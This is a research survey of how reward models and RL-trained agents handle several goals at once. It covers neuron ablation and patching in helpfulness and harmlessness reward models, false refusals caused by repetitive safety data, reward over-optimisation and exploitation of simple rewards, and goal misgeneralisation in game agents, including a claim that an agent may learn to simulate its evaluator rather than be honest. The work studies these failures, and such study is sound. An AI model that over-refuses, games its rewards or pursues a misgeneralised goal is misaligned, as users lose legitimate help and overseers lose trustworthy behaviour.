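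The fit isn't perfect, because reversing the harmlessness-only models' choices on LLMBar Manual gives 35%, well above the helpfulness-only models' 21%, so harmlessness training may also have taught something useful. Researchers could add irrelevant detail to both good and bad answers and see whether the harmlessness-only models lower both scores equally.

### Switching off each goal's neurons

Tanwar and Atanasova next looked for the neurons behind these scores. They ranked neurons by their average activation on each goal's data, took roughly the top 10%, and ablated them by setting their activations to zero.

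Ablating the harmlessness neurons in the harmlessness-only models lowered accuracy on harmlessness tasks by about 12 points and slightly raised it on helpfulness tasks. Ablating the helpfulness neurons in the helpfulness-only models lowered accuracy on helpfulness tasks by about 7 points and raised it on harmlessness tasks by about 5. Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that each set of neurons supports its own goal and suppresses the other.

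A simpler possibility is that ablation makes the models' choices more random. That would lower accuracy where it was above 50% and raise it where it was below, which is mostly what happened. In the harmlessness-only models, accuracy fell from 99% to 71% on the XSTest requests that call for refusal and rose from 6% to 33% on those that call for an answer. The models' reward scores for good and bad answers also moved closer together. The ablated neurons clearly matter, since ablating randomly chosen ones had less effect, but the gains on the other goal don't show that these neurons were suppressing it.

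Setting these neurons to zero is also a problem. Tanwar and Atanasova picked them because their activations are usually high, so zero is an unusual value that could disrupt the network in ways unrelated to either goal. Replacing each activation with its average is a common alternative, but the results varied too much between runs to be useful. Zero ablation had almost no effect on some of the GPT-2 Large models.

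### Shared neurons that push in opposite directions

The neuron sets for the two goals overlapped by about 50%, compared with 30% for random sets with the same distribution across layers. Tanwar and Atanasova describe the shared neurons as nearly half of each set and under 5% of all neurons. (Their formula divides the shared neurons by all neurons in either set. By that measure, an overlap of 50% would mean that two thirds of each set was shared, or nearly 7% of all neurons.)

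In the mixed models, ablating the shared neurons lowered accuracy by 10.0 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 points on helpfulness tasks. Ablating the neurons specific to one goal lowered it by at most 1.2 points on average. The mixed models therefore relied mainly on neurons important for both goals.

Shared neurons could help the mixed model if they encoded something useful for both goals, such as whether an answer addresses the request. Tanwar and Atanasova tested this with activation patching. They ran a single-goal model, copied the activations of its shared neurons into the mixed model, and recorded whether accuracy rose or fell. They did this with each kind of single-goal model and compared the two patches, scoring +1 if both changed accuracy in the same direction, −1 if they changed it in opposite directions, and 0 if neither had an effect.

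| Neurons patched | Harmlessness tasks | Helpfulness tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | −0.50 | −0.04 |
| Random, as a control for shared | +0.38 | +0.09 |
| Specific to one goal | +0.38 | +0.03 |
| Random, as a control for specific | 0.00 | +0.02 |

On harmlessness tasks, the shared neurons usually pushed the mixed model in opposite directions, depending on which model their activations came from. This is good evidence that the same neurons had learned incompatible codes. On helpfulness tasks, the activations pushed it in the same direction about as often as in opposite directions, so the score was close to zero. The method also counts small and large changes equally. Tanwar and Atanasova's general conclusion that the goals compete for the same neurons is therefore well supported only for harmlessness tasks.

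All of this evidence comes from one dataset, and Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers agreed with the workers' choices only about 63% of the time. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024), an audit of the dataset, criticises its concept of harmlessness and the quality of its data, and reports that models trained on it can be more overcautious for some demographic groups than for others. The conflict inside the reward models may partly reflect how these workers and their instructions defined harmlessness.

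### The same neurons in larger language models

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern in versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma with about 7 billion weights. They trained some of these language models on the harmlessness half of the comparisons and others on the helpfulness half, without a separate reward model. Many of the same neurons mattered for both goals, while the neurons used for reasoning and information extraction were mostly different.

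They also patched the activations of about 15,000 shared neurons from one kind of model into the other. Activations from the helpfulness model made the safety model more helpful and less safe. Patching in the other direction made the helpfulness model safer and less helpful. Both results held in all three model families, so the conflict isn't limited to very small models.

However, these experiments didn't include a jointly trained model, so they don't show that the conflict would persist under joint training in a model of this size. The training method may also exaggerate the conflict. Chen and colleagues kept the original weights fixed and only rescaled the activations of existing neurons, so the models could differ only in how strongly the same neurons were activated. Ordinary training could have built new features instead.

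### Safety in a separate subspace

Another approach is to keep safety training from interfering with the model's other abilities. In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tried this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on to each weight matrix. The add-on can change the matrix in only a few directions, usually eight in their experiments.

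They trained models with 7 to 8 billion weights to refuse 4,000 jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training. For Qwen2.5-7B, the results were as follows, in per cent:

| Training | Successful jailbreaks | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 40.1 | 71.2 |
| All weights, safety data only | 0.1 | 60.4 |
| All weights, safety and general data | 16.3 | 61.4 |
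| LoRA, safety data only | 7.8 | 70.2 |

LoRA gave a much better compromise than training all the weights on a mixture of safety and general data. It worked less well for Mistral, whose score on a general knowledge test fell from 56.8% to 53.4%.

Mou and colleagues explain this by comparing the main directions of the add-on with those of the original weights. Their similarity, measured as the largest cosine between any two directions, was typically below 0.1 for LoRA and above 0.4 when all the weights were trained. They conclude that LoRA puts safety in a nearly separate subspace. But unrelated directions are almost perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions and about 200 weight matrices to search, the largest cosine would be roughly 0.06 by chance. The low figure shows that the add-on avoids the model's main directions, but not that it has found a special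 place for safety. (Add-ons for finance and code did overlap more with the original weights, so LoRA alone doesn't guarantee separation.)

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, found no separate subspace for safety in five Llama and Qwen models. They identified the directions in which alignment or safety training had changed the weights most, then fine-tuned the models on either maths problems or harmful answers. Keeping only the part of the new weight change that lay in those directions preserved more of the gain in maths, or of the increase in harmfulness, than keeping an equally large part in random directions. When they fine-tuned on a mixture of maths and harmful answers and removed those directions from the change, harmfulness and maths accuracy fell together.

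These findings are easier to reconcile than the papers' titles suggest. Ponkshe and colleagues found that directions from earlier alignment and safety training affect learning in general. Mou and colleagues also found substantial overlap when they trained all the weights, but avoided it by restricting the form of the weight change and leaving out all the general data. Their method is a way to protect a model's existing abilities, and it is not evidence that training on conflicting goals together improves the model's features.

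### Repetitive refusals

Some of the apparent conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness may come from the wording of the training data. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions*, by Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), examines false refusals, in which a model turns down a harmless request. They found that the answers in safety datasets are very repetitive, and many refusals start with phrases like "I'm sorry, but". In general training data, 20.5% of two-word sequences were distinct, compared with 4.8% to 15.2% in three safety datasets.

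They then trained Llama-3.2-1B on mixtures with different shares of safety data. The false refusal rate on XSTest was 63% with no safety data, 84% with 40% safety data, and 97% with only safety data. Liu and colleagues argue that the model memorises standard refusals and then overuses them. This is plausible, but they didn't vary how often the refusals were repeated while keeping the share of safety data fixed. The 63% rate without any safety data also needs another explanation.

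An added loss term reduced false refusals without making the model less safe. On XSTest, the model's score for handling harmless requests correctly rose from 0.51 to 0.86. It isn't clear why this worked, because the term is described in the abstract as penalising activations that vary mainly along a few directions, but the formula in the paper rewards them.

If repetitive refusals are a cause of the conflict, the goals themselves may be more compatible than the shortcuts that models learn for them. The shortcuts "longer and more eager is better" and "a short apology is better" contradict each other for every request, whereas a model can both answer reasonable requests well and refuse harmful ones. More varied refusals might therefore reduce the conflict inside a reward model without changing either goal.

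### Model size and the concept of a good answer

The SmolLM2 results change a lot with model size, which is the clearest reason for caution about the small reward models. The table compares Tanwar and Atanasova's average accuracies, in per cent, for the mixed models and for those trained only on the relevant goal.

| Number of weights | Harmlessness tasks, one goal | Harmlessness tasks, both goals | Helpfulness tasks, one goal | Helpfulness tasks, both goals |
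|---|---|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 69.3 | 50.7 | 50.9 | 50.2 |
| 360 million | 71.1 | 62.8 | 52.8 | 51.0 |
| 1.7 billion | 72.5 | 72.1 | 58.3 | 57.8 |

The smallest mixed model loses almost 19 points on harmlessness tasks, while the largest loses less than one point on either set. GPT-2 doesn't improve steadily with size, so size may not be the only cause. But Bai and colleagues found a similar trend over a much wider range of sizes. When they made the harmlessness loss count ten times as much, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in a reward model with 13 million weights and by 1.5% in one with 52 billion. They suggest that larger models are better at separating reasonable requests from harmful ones. The trend also fits the earlier evidence that some interference comes from a lack of capacity.

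In the small models, joint training produced a useful ability to tell when to refuse, which neither goal produced alone. Always answering and always refusing both fail on the combined data, so adding a second goal made these shortcuts insufficient. Joint training did not produce a more general concept of a good answer. On LLMBar, impressive but wrong answers fooled the mixed models about as often as they fooled the helpfulness-only models. On harmlessness tasks, the shared neurons carried codes that worked against each other.

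A larger network may learn compatible codes, or it may just have enough room to keep incompatible ones apart. Its accuracy doesn't show which, and Tanwar and Atanasova report the patching results only as averages over models. Separate results for the 1.7-billion-weight models would show whether their shared neurons still push in opposite directions even though their accuracy hardly drops.

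## Can a language model improve on several rewards at once, and does that prevent it from exploiting them?

A language model trained on a reward model's scores can drift towards kinds of answer that the reward model never saw in its own training. Developers who want the language model to satisfy several rewards usually rely on scalarisation and give each answer y the score

s(y) = λ₁r₁(y) + λ₂r₂(y) + …,

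where each r is a reward, such as accuracy or brevity, and each λ is its weight. Training makes answers with above-average scores more likely, and the average score can rise this way while one of the rewards falls.

### When a training step raises a reward

Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, derive a condition for this. If p(y) is the current probability of answer y, an idealised training step picks new probabilities q that maximise

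E_q[s] − (1/η) KL(q‖p).

Here E_q[s] is the average score under q, the KL divergence measures how far q has moved from p, and η is the step size. The best q multiplies each answer's probability by e^(ηs(y)) and then rescales the results to add up to 1. For a small step, this gives

q(y) ≈ p(y) [1 + η(s(y) − s̄)],

where s̄ is the current average score. Multiplying each change in probability by the answer's reward rₘ and adding up gives the change in the average of that reward:

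change in rₘ ≈ η Σ p(y) rₘ(y) (s(y) − s̄) = η Cov(rₘ, s).

So a small step raises a reward only if answers that score well on it also tend to have high combined scores. If the combined score is a weighted sum, its covariance with the reward rₘ is λ₁Cov(rₘ, r₁) + λ₂Cov(rₘ, r₂) + … . One of these terms is the reward's own variance times its weight, which is never negative, so the reward falls only if the other terms add up to a negative number that outweighs it.

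Suppose a model gives one of two answers to a maths problem, each half the time. The long answer is correct, with accuracy 1 and brevity 0.2. The short answer is wrong, with accuracy 0 and brevity 0.9. Accuracy has a variance of 0.25 and a covariance with brevity of −0.175. With equal weights, accuracy's covariance with the weighted score is 0.5 × 0.25 − 0.5 × 0.175 = +0.0375. With weights of 0.4 on accuracy and 0.6 on brevity, the covariance is 0.4 × 0.25 − 0.6 × 0.175 = −0.005.

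| Weights (accuracy, brevity) | Score of long, correct answer | Score of short, wrong answer | Accuracy after one step with η = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 53.7% |
| 0.4, 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 49.5% |

The break-even weight for accuracy is about 0.41. Just below it, accuracy falls only slightly with each step, but the losses add up. With weights of 0.4 and 0.6, a hundred steps would cut accuracy to about 12%.

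One reward has to fall in this example, because the two answers rank in opposite orders on accuracy and brevity. Both rewards can rise if the model sometimes gives a third answer that is correct and short, with accuracy 1 and brevity 0.9. If all three answers are equally likely, training with weights of 0.4 and 0.6 raises both rewards. If the third answer appears only 1% of the time, accuracy still falls at first and recovers only once training has made that answer common. A real model may never produce such an answer during training, in which case training can't reinforce it. Whether two rewards conflict therefore depends partly on how often the model already gives answers that score well on both.

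### Nine methods, two generations of model

Lu and Jiang trained small Qwen models, Alibaba's open language models, on the competition problems in MATH-500. They used three rewards, each worth 0 or 1. A response earns the accuracy reward if its final answer is correct. It earns the clarity reward if it contains a final answer and signs of step-by-step structure, such as two words like "first" and "then". It earns the conciseness reward if it is shorter than the average of all training responses so far, so the standard gets stricter as responses shrink.

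They compared ten ways of combining the rewards or their gradients, including the plain weighted sum, MGDA and a new method of their own. They counted a run as interference if one reward fell clearly from its peak while another improved. On two versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B, this happened in 18 of 20 runs, and accuracy was always the reward that fell. On the newer Qwen3-1.7B, eight of the ten methods improved all three rewards, one failed to learn, and only the plain weighted sum showed interference. Larger models followed the same pattern, with accuracy falling from 0.67 to 0.51 on Qwen2.5-7B but rising from 0.31 to 0.80 on Qwen3-8B.

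Reinforcement learning can be unstable even with a single reward, so the researchers also trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on each reward alone.

| Trained on | Accuracy | Clarity | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.02 | 0.03 | 989 |
| Accuracy | 0.54 | 0.89 | 505 |
| Clarity | 0.13 | 0.95 | 1,020 |
| Conciseness | 0.00 | 0.00 | 2 |
| All three, equally weighted | 0.36 | 0.99 | 113 |

Adding the other two rewards lowered accuracy by 18 points. Accuracy and clarity are clearly compatible, though, since training on accuracy alone raised clarity from 0.03 to 0.89. Training on clarity alone helped accuracy only temporarily, with accuracy averaging 0.42 early in training and then dropping to 0.13.

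Gradient conflict doesn't explain the lost accuracy, because the cosines between the rewards' gradients were mostly zero or positive, even on the models where accuracy fell. The covariance law doesn't explain it either. Almost no training problem had a negative covariance for accuracy, yet test accuracy fell from 0.50 to 0.36. Lu and Jiang reply that the law describes only a single step, but if the steps are small, it should hold at each of them. A more likely explanation is that the derivation lets the answers to each problem change independently, whereas a network uses the same weights for all problems. Learning to shorten the answer to an easy problem may also shorten the answer to a hard one. Lu and Jiang did not test this explanation.

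To explain why the models differ, they prove that training on the combined score converges more reliably under certain conditions, including that the model already gives the best answer a high probability. This fits the example with three answers. However, some quantities in the theorem require too much computation to calculate for a real language model, so the explanation remains untested.

### Raising the weight of a neglected reward

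The COVER method tracks each reward's covariance with the training signal and raises the reward's weight when that covariance drops below a target. In the best case on Qwen2.5-1.5B, its final accuracy was 0.435, compared with 0.358 for a plain weighted sum of the rewards.

This is a smaller success than it sounds. It required a target of 0.40, but the covariance usually stayed between 0.05 and 0.16, so the controller raised the accuracy weight at every step until it made up 74% of the total. Conciseness fell from 0.96 to 0.86. Targets of 0.15 or lower produced no gain. Giving accuracy more weight from the start might have worked as well, but Lu and Jiang don't report that comparison for MATH-500. On Qwen2.5-7B, the most reliable target was 0.10, and 0.40 made training less stable.

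A penalty on large outputs had worked against gradient starvation in image classifiers. Applied to the language model, it made the model choose tokens at random at every strength tested, even when accuracy was the only reward.

### Rewards that mostly agree

*ORPG* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights on helpfulness and harmlessness, which seem to conflict more obviously than accuracy and clarity do. The gradients for the two objectives still pointed in similar directions for most of training. When the two gradients were simply added, their average cosine fell from 0.69 in the first third of training to 0.52 in the last, and they never conflicted.

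Their method therefore does most of its work on gradients that agree. If one gradient is nine times as long as the other, it dominates the sum. The method moves the sum part of the way towards a version in which the ratio is only three to one, the square root of nine, and keeps the overall length the same. For gradients that conflict, it uses PCGrad. Two reward models scored the results on new prompts:

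| How the gradients were combined | Useful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 5.19 | 6.70 |
| PCGrad only | 5.21 | 6.71 |
| Rebalancing only | 5.56 | 6.86 |
| Both | 5.59 | 6.90 |

The first two rows differ only by chance, because there were no conflicts for PCGrad to remove. Nearly all of the gain came from rebalancing. When the method included rebalancing, conflicts did appear late in training. In the full version, they occurred in 19% of the updates in the last third of training. By then, the model scored much higher on both rewards, so these conflicts may indicate that it was approaching a real trade-off.

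Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, found that some maths rewards help each other. They trained separate copies of Qwen3-8B on rewards for accuracy, clarity and conciseness. The copies trained on accuracy and clarity gave similar probabilities to the same text throughout training, while the probabilities from the copy trained on conciseness grew steadily more different from both.

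Lu and colleagues used this kind of relationship to set the weights during training. At each step, a reward's weight grows in proportion to the exponential of the dot product between its own gradient and the sum of all the gradients. A reward gains weight if its gradient is large or if following it also helps the others. The weight on conciseness soon fell from a third to about 0.2, and most of the lost weight moved to accuracy. With one training algorithm, the best checkpoints (saved versions of the model) averaged 83.6% accuracy with 650 tokens per answer, while the best fixed weights for accuracy needed 831 tokens to reach the same accuracy. With another algorithm, accuracy rose from 76.4% to 80.2%. But on Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-8B, shorter answers meant lower accuracy and the method gave little benefit. The researchers suspect that these models had already reached their limits in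 pretraining or lacked the capacity to learn all the objectives.

How the rewards are defined may matter more than how they are combined. In their maths experiments, Fang and colleagues compared the lengths of correct answers only with each other, so a wrong answer gained nothing from being short. In the two-answer example, brevity would no longer favour the wrong answer. With this change, even a plain sum of gradients reached 66.0% accuracy on five sets of maths problems, and their full method reached 66.7%. The usual method, which combined the rewards first and also rewarded short wrong answers, reached 60.7%. Its answers were much shorter, so part of the difference reflects a trade-off between accuracy and length.

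### Tolerating conflict, or keeping values apart

Other recent methods assume that rewards conflict more strongly. In *Beyond Compromise*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that methods which never let any reward get worse can get stuck at a poor compromise. When an answer scores poorly on one reward but well enough on the others, their method gives the poor score less weight. It restores the full weight as the advantage on the other rewards shrinks. The method therefore treats conflict as a temporary obstacle to better solutions rather than a source of them.

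In *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) train a language model directly on comparisons, without a reward model, by making preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones. Each objective has its own comparisons and gradient. An existing method corrects the combined step towards whichever objective would improve least, but this correction can override the user's priorities. Chen, Li and colleagues cap each objective's weight in the correction at the weight the user chose. If the user gives safety a weight of 0.2 and the correction would give it 0.6, the cap reduces it to 0.2. They report better trade-offs in summarisation and safety than other methods without reward models.

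In *Multi-Value Alignment for LLMs via Value Decorrelation and Extrapolation*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025) train a separate set of weight changes for each value, penalise statistical dependence between the sets, and then add them together in different proportions. They treat a large average dot product between two values' gradients as harmful interference, but a large positive dot product means that a step for one value also helps the other. Their method may still work, but keeping the values independent could remove useful sharing between them.

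### Over-optimisation

A language model can score well on every reward and still write bad answers, because rewards are imperfect measures of what people want. Over-optimisation occurs when further training raises the reward but lowers the quality of the answers.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this in 2022 by letting a large reward model stand in for human judges. It labelled comparisons, a smaller reward model learned from those labels, and a language model trained on the smaller one's scores. The large model's score first rose and then fell, roughly following

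true score = d(α − β log d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and α and β depend on the reward model. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, for example, the true score peaks at 1.36 when d is 2.7 and is back to zero when d is 7.4. The smaller reward model's score keeps rising throughout.

The covariance law describes the same problem if true quality counts as one more objective, with a weight of zero. Its covariance with the combined score is then

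λ₁Cov(quality, r₁) + λ₂Cov(quality, r₂) + … .

Early in training, better answers usually get higher rewards, and this sum is positive. It can turn negative once the remaining differences in reward come mostly from flaws in the reward, such as favoring longer answers. A second reward helps if it still tracks quality where the first one fails. That depends on whether the two rewards have the same flaws, not on whether they conflict in general.

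### Constraints on the rewards

In constrained RLHF, a developer sets limits on some rewards instead of fixing all the weights. To make a model helpful while keeping its average safety reward above b, training looks for the model that maximises

E[r_help + λ(r_safe − b)] − β KL,

while λ adjusts automatically. It rises when safety is below b and falls, though never below zero, when safety is above b.

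In 2023, Moskovitz and colleagues used constraints to counter over-optimisation. They found that with several reward models, the point at which quality starts to fall depends on how the rewards correlate, so limits that are safe for each reward alone may be wrong for the combination. Their method learns weights that keep each reward within the range where it is still a useful guide, and this improved the measured quality of a small dialogue model. The method caps rewards, whereas the safety constraint above sets a minimum. Its weakness is that finding the right cap requires an independent measure of quality, and a developer who had a reliable measure that was easy to obtain could simply train on it.

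Constraints can also make training unstable. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, illustrate this with a problem in which one player changes x to raise xy while another changes y to lower it. The solution is x = y = 0, but if both players take ordinary gradient steps of size 0.1 at the same time, they spiral outwards, and after 1,000 steps they are about 145 times as far from the solution as when they started. The average of all the steps may still be close to the solution, but developers deploy the final model. Li and colleagues prove that the final model converges if each update also predicts the next one, though for real networks it converges only to a point near the solution. The proof takes the learned rewards as given, so it doesn't protect against flaws in them.

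### Ensembles of reward models

An ensemble uses several reward models for the same objective. Suppose a good answer gets scores of 1.8, 1.9 and 2.0 from three reward models, and an answer that exploits a flaw gets 0.5, 3.0 and 4.0. The exploit has the higher average, 2.5 against 1.9, but the lower minimum, so training on the minimum favours the good answer. Training can also use the average minus a penalty for disagreement among the models.

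Coste and colleagues tested both rules in 2023, using a large reward model in place of human judges. When the language model wrote many answers and the ensemble picked the best, the rules almost eliminated over-optimisation and improved final performance by up to 70%. In reinforcement learning, the rules reduced over-optimisation, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it. The benefits held even when the researchers made a quarter of the preference labels wrong.

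Eisenstein and colleagues were less optimistic the same year. They found that reward models with similar accuracy on ordinary data could disagree widely about a language model's outputs once it had trained against one of them. Ensembles reduced exploitation, especially when their members were pretrained separately and didn't differ only in fine-tuning. But some exploits survived because every member made the same mistake. In the example above, if all three models overrate long answers and give the exploit 3.8, 3.9 and 4.0, the minimum rule also picks the exploit.

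The two results are consistent. An ensemble protects against errors that differ between its members. Because those members have compatible objectives, this is evidence that varied measurements help, not that conflicting goals do. Removing the reward model doesn't solve the problem either. Rafailov and colleagues found in 2024 that models trained directly on comparisons also over-optimise.

### Exploiting several rewards together

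Lu and Jiang used simple rules as rewards, which makes exploitation easy to see. In a summarisation task, one reward measured coverage, or how much of a reference summary the model's text included. Another measured overlap, or how much of the model's text appeared in the reference, and a third rewarded brevity. Although the coverage reward should have prevented very short summaries, they shrank from 44 tokens to about 4. Overlap rose from 0.16 to 0.79, while coverage fell from 0.24 to 0.05. The other two rewards favoured tiny summaries and outweighed coverage, even though COVER kept raising the weight on coverage.

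In a test of following instructions, two rewards conflicted directly. The "helpfulness" reward counted words, up to 150, and the conciseness reward favoured answers shorter than the running average. The model trained with MGDA nearly satisfied both, scoring 1.00 and 0.96, but it followed only 54% of the instructions, compared with 69% for the plain weighted sum. It had probably learned to write slightly more than 150 words. The conflict usefully limited the length of the answers, but the "helpfulness" reward still measured only word count.

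### Trained rewards and independent tests

Fang and colleagues report higher usefulness and harmlessness scores, but they measured them with the same reward models that they used to train the language model. Although the test prompts were new, the reward models still had the same flaws, which the language model could have learned to exploit during training. The researchers also switched off the KL penalty for this experiment, which removed a common safeguard against over-optimisation. The higher scores could therefore reflect better answers, over-optimisation, or both.

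Tan and colleagues add a separate language model as a judge. Their results for harmlessness on Llama-3.1-8B show how far the two measures can diverge. (The labels of their two single-reward models appear to be swapped, so the first row goes by the scores.)

| Training | Harmlessness reward | Judge's harmlessness rating |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness only | 1.12 | 8.71 |
| Averaging the weights of separately trained models | −0.09 | 8.33 |
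| Stating the desired rewards in the prompt | −0.10 | 8.56 |
| MGDA-style gradients | −0.33 | 8.87 |
| Their method | 0.18 | 9.28 |

The model trained only on harmlessness had by far the highest reward, but the judge preferred two of the models also trained for helpfulness. The same two methods also beat harmlessness alone in a model with about 1 billion weights. This is some evidence that a second reward can limit exploitation of the first. However, the other two combined methods did worse than harmlessness alone, and the judge is a model that may be biased. The table also gives only final scores, so we can't tell whether quality had peaked earlier.

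Maths provides a firmer test because an answer is either right or wrong. On problems outside their training set, Fang and colleagues raised accuracy by 1.1 points over the starting model and cut response length by 19%. A language model can therefore improve on two objectives at once, and the gains can carry over to new problems. But Fang and colleagues didn't train a model on accuracy alone, so accuracy might have risen more without the second reward. Lu and Jiang did make that comparison, and training on accuracy alone worked much better.

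### Outputs, gradients and weights, but not activations

Almost none of this research examines the models' representations. Lu and Jiang measured gradients, as did Fang and colleagues. Lu and colleagues compared output probabilities, and Xu and colleagues separated weight changes. The models trained on accuracy and on clarity produced similar outputs, but they may not have similar features, since networks can produce the same output in very different ways internally. The closest evidence about representations is still the finding that helpfulness and harmlessness share neurons.

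The accuracy-only and three-reward versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B would be a good starting point for a direct test. Researchers could freeze both, give them the same worked solutions from an unfamiliar area of maths, and fit linear probes to predict whether each solution is correct. A fair comparison would also need an earlier checkpoint of the accuracy-only model that matches the three-reward model's accuracy. If the probes worked equally well on the matched models, the extra rewards probably changed how the model writes more than how it represents correctness.

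## Do agents trained on varied tasks and goals learn the intended goal?

It is hard to tell whether a chatbot has learned the intended goal because nobody can write that goal down exactly, but the designer of a small game can. Reinforcement learning trains an agent, a network that chooses actions, by making the actions that lead to more reward more likely. If the only reward is for touching a coin, the intended goal is to get the coin, and researchers can move the coin to test whether the agent has learned that goal.

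### Running past the coin

In CoinRun, a simple video game, the agent starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, then tested them on levels where it could be anywhere. The agents still got past the obstacles, but they usually ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, which means that an agent stays competent in a new setting but pursues a different goal from the one rewarded in training. It differs from a capability failure, in which the agent dies or gets stuck.

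During training, going right and getting the coin earned the same reward, so the agent could not learn the difference from the reward. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the agent had the same problem even after training on 100,000 different levels. It got the coin in 59.1% of test levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. Agents often run into the coin by accident, and the small difference may only mean that the trained agent died or got stuck less often.

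Varying the goal's location during training did help. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, agents missed it much less often in the test, and randomizing more levels helped more. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that varying the coin's position within the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for agents to find it anywhere. More variation was necessary in a maze game, where agents trained to find cheese in the top right corner kept relying on its location until the region where it could appear was quite large.

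The agent's actor, which chooses actions, and its critic, which estimates future reward, seem to have learned different wrong goals. In CoinRun, the critic's estimates were highest at the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no clear difference to them. When Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the end wall, the actor kept going right in all 114 cases, although the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall. This suggests that the actor had learned to move right and the critic had learned to value being at the wall.

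Training data sometimes doesn't determine which goal is intended. Langosco and colleagues trained a maze agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. This would be a failure if the designer wanted it to seek lines, but nothing in training had separated colour from shape. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that training in an environment that is ambiguous between goals can generally lead to goal misgeneralisation. The paper applies this to an agent trained on an evaluator's feedback, which may learn to simulate the evaluator instead of being honest, even if every evaluation in training is correct.

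### Why average reward tolerates a wrong goal

Including a few training levels where the two goals require different behavior is not always enough to teach the intended one. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. Suppose a mouse gets a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese, and the cheese is in the top left corner in 99% of mazes. A mouse that always finds the cheese averages 1, while one that always runs to the corner averages at least 0.99, so ordinary training only weakly favors the first.

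Their first theorem states this formally for training that finds a policy (a rule for choosing actions) whose average reward is within ε of the best possible. Let α be the share of training levels that are revealing. With rewards scaled from 0 to 1, a policy that pursues the wrong goal loses at most 1 on each revealing level and nothing on the others, so it loses at most α on average. If α ≤ ε, training can therefore produce that policy, though the theorem doesn't show that it will.

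Adding more mazes of the same kind doesn't change this. If 1% of mazes are revealing, a set of 1,000 has ten of them and a set of 100,000 has a thousand, but an agent that ignores the cheese loses at most 1% of the reward in either set.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training for minimax regret instead. The regret of a policy π in a level θ is

regret(π, θ) = best possible reward in θ − reward of π in θ.

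Training then looks for the policy with the lowest regret when an adversary chooses levels to maximize that regret. The mouse that runs to the corner has no regret in ordinary mazes and a regret of up to 1 in revealing ones, so the adversary keeps choosing revealing mazes until the mouse learns to go to the cheese.

The second theorem guarantees that this works if the optimisation succeeds. A policy that can see the whole level could in principle act optimally in every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of zero has a regret of at most ε on any mixture of levels, however rare they were in the original training data.

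An adversary that minimised the agent's reward would be less useful than one that maximises regret. It could choose mazes where walls block off the cheese. The best possible reward in such a maze is zero, so the regret is also zero, and a regret-maximising adversary gains nothing by choosing it.

The policy that is best in every maze also has the highest average reward, so minimax regret involves no trade-off with ordinary performance, unlike adversarial training for image classifiers. The worst-case requirement helps by changing which mazes the agent practises on.

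### How well the search works

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three small maze games. In the first, the cheese was usually in a corner, and in the second it was usually on a dish. In the third, the agent earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Most training levels had few keys and many chests, so an agent could do well by collecting every key it saw. The levels that could distinguish this strategy from the intended goal of opening chests had many keys and few chests.

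When levels were drawn at random, agents learned the wrong goal in the corner and chest games until about 10% of levels were revealing. In the dish game, about 1% was enough, so CoinRun's 2% is not a general rule. Two other methods estimate regret and replay the levels where it is highest. One only replays levels that have already come up, and the other also makes small random edits to them. In the corner game, agents trained with any version of these methods learned the right goal when 1% of levels were revealing.

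The weak point is estimating regret, because the best possible reward in a level is usually unknown. A simple estimate subtracts the agent's recent average reward in that level from the highest it has earned there. If the agent has never done well in a revealing level, the estimate stays low and the adversary passes over it. This happened in the chest game, where the editing method with the simple estimate did worse than training on random levels. When the researchers calculated the best possible reward exactly, the same method was robust in all three games at every nonzero share they tried, down to 0.001%. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) also finds current estimates too poor to identify the hardest levels, and reports substantial improvements with a new one.

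The designer doesn't need to know in advance which wrong goal the agent might learn, but the training system must be able to produce situations that reveal it, and the reward must be correct in those situations. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in these unusual cases. If a chatbot is trained on a reward model, an adversary might find the reward model's mistakes and train the chatbot to repeat them.

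### Old goals persist

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) changed the goal, whereas the experiments above changed the levels and kept the reward the same. Brown and Young trained agents to reach an object with a given colour and shape in a maze, such as a red cross. Of the 108 agents, 12 learned one goal each, and the other 96 learned one goal and then trained on a second. Brown and Young then put two objects in each maze and recorded which one the agent reached first. They used 276 pairs of objects, some with colours and shapes that no agent had trained on.

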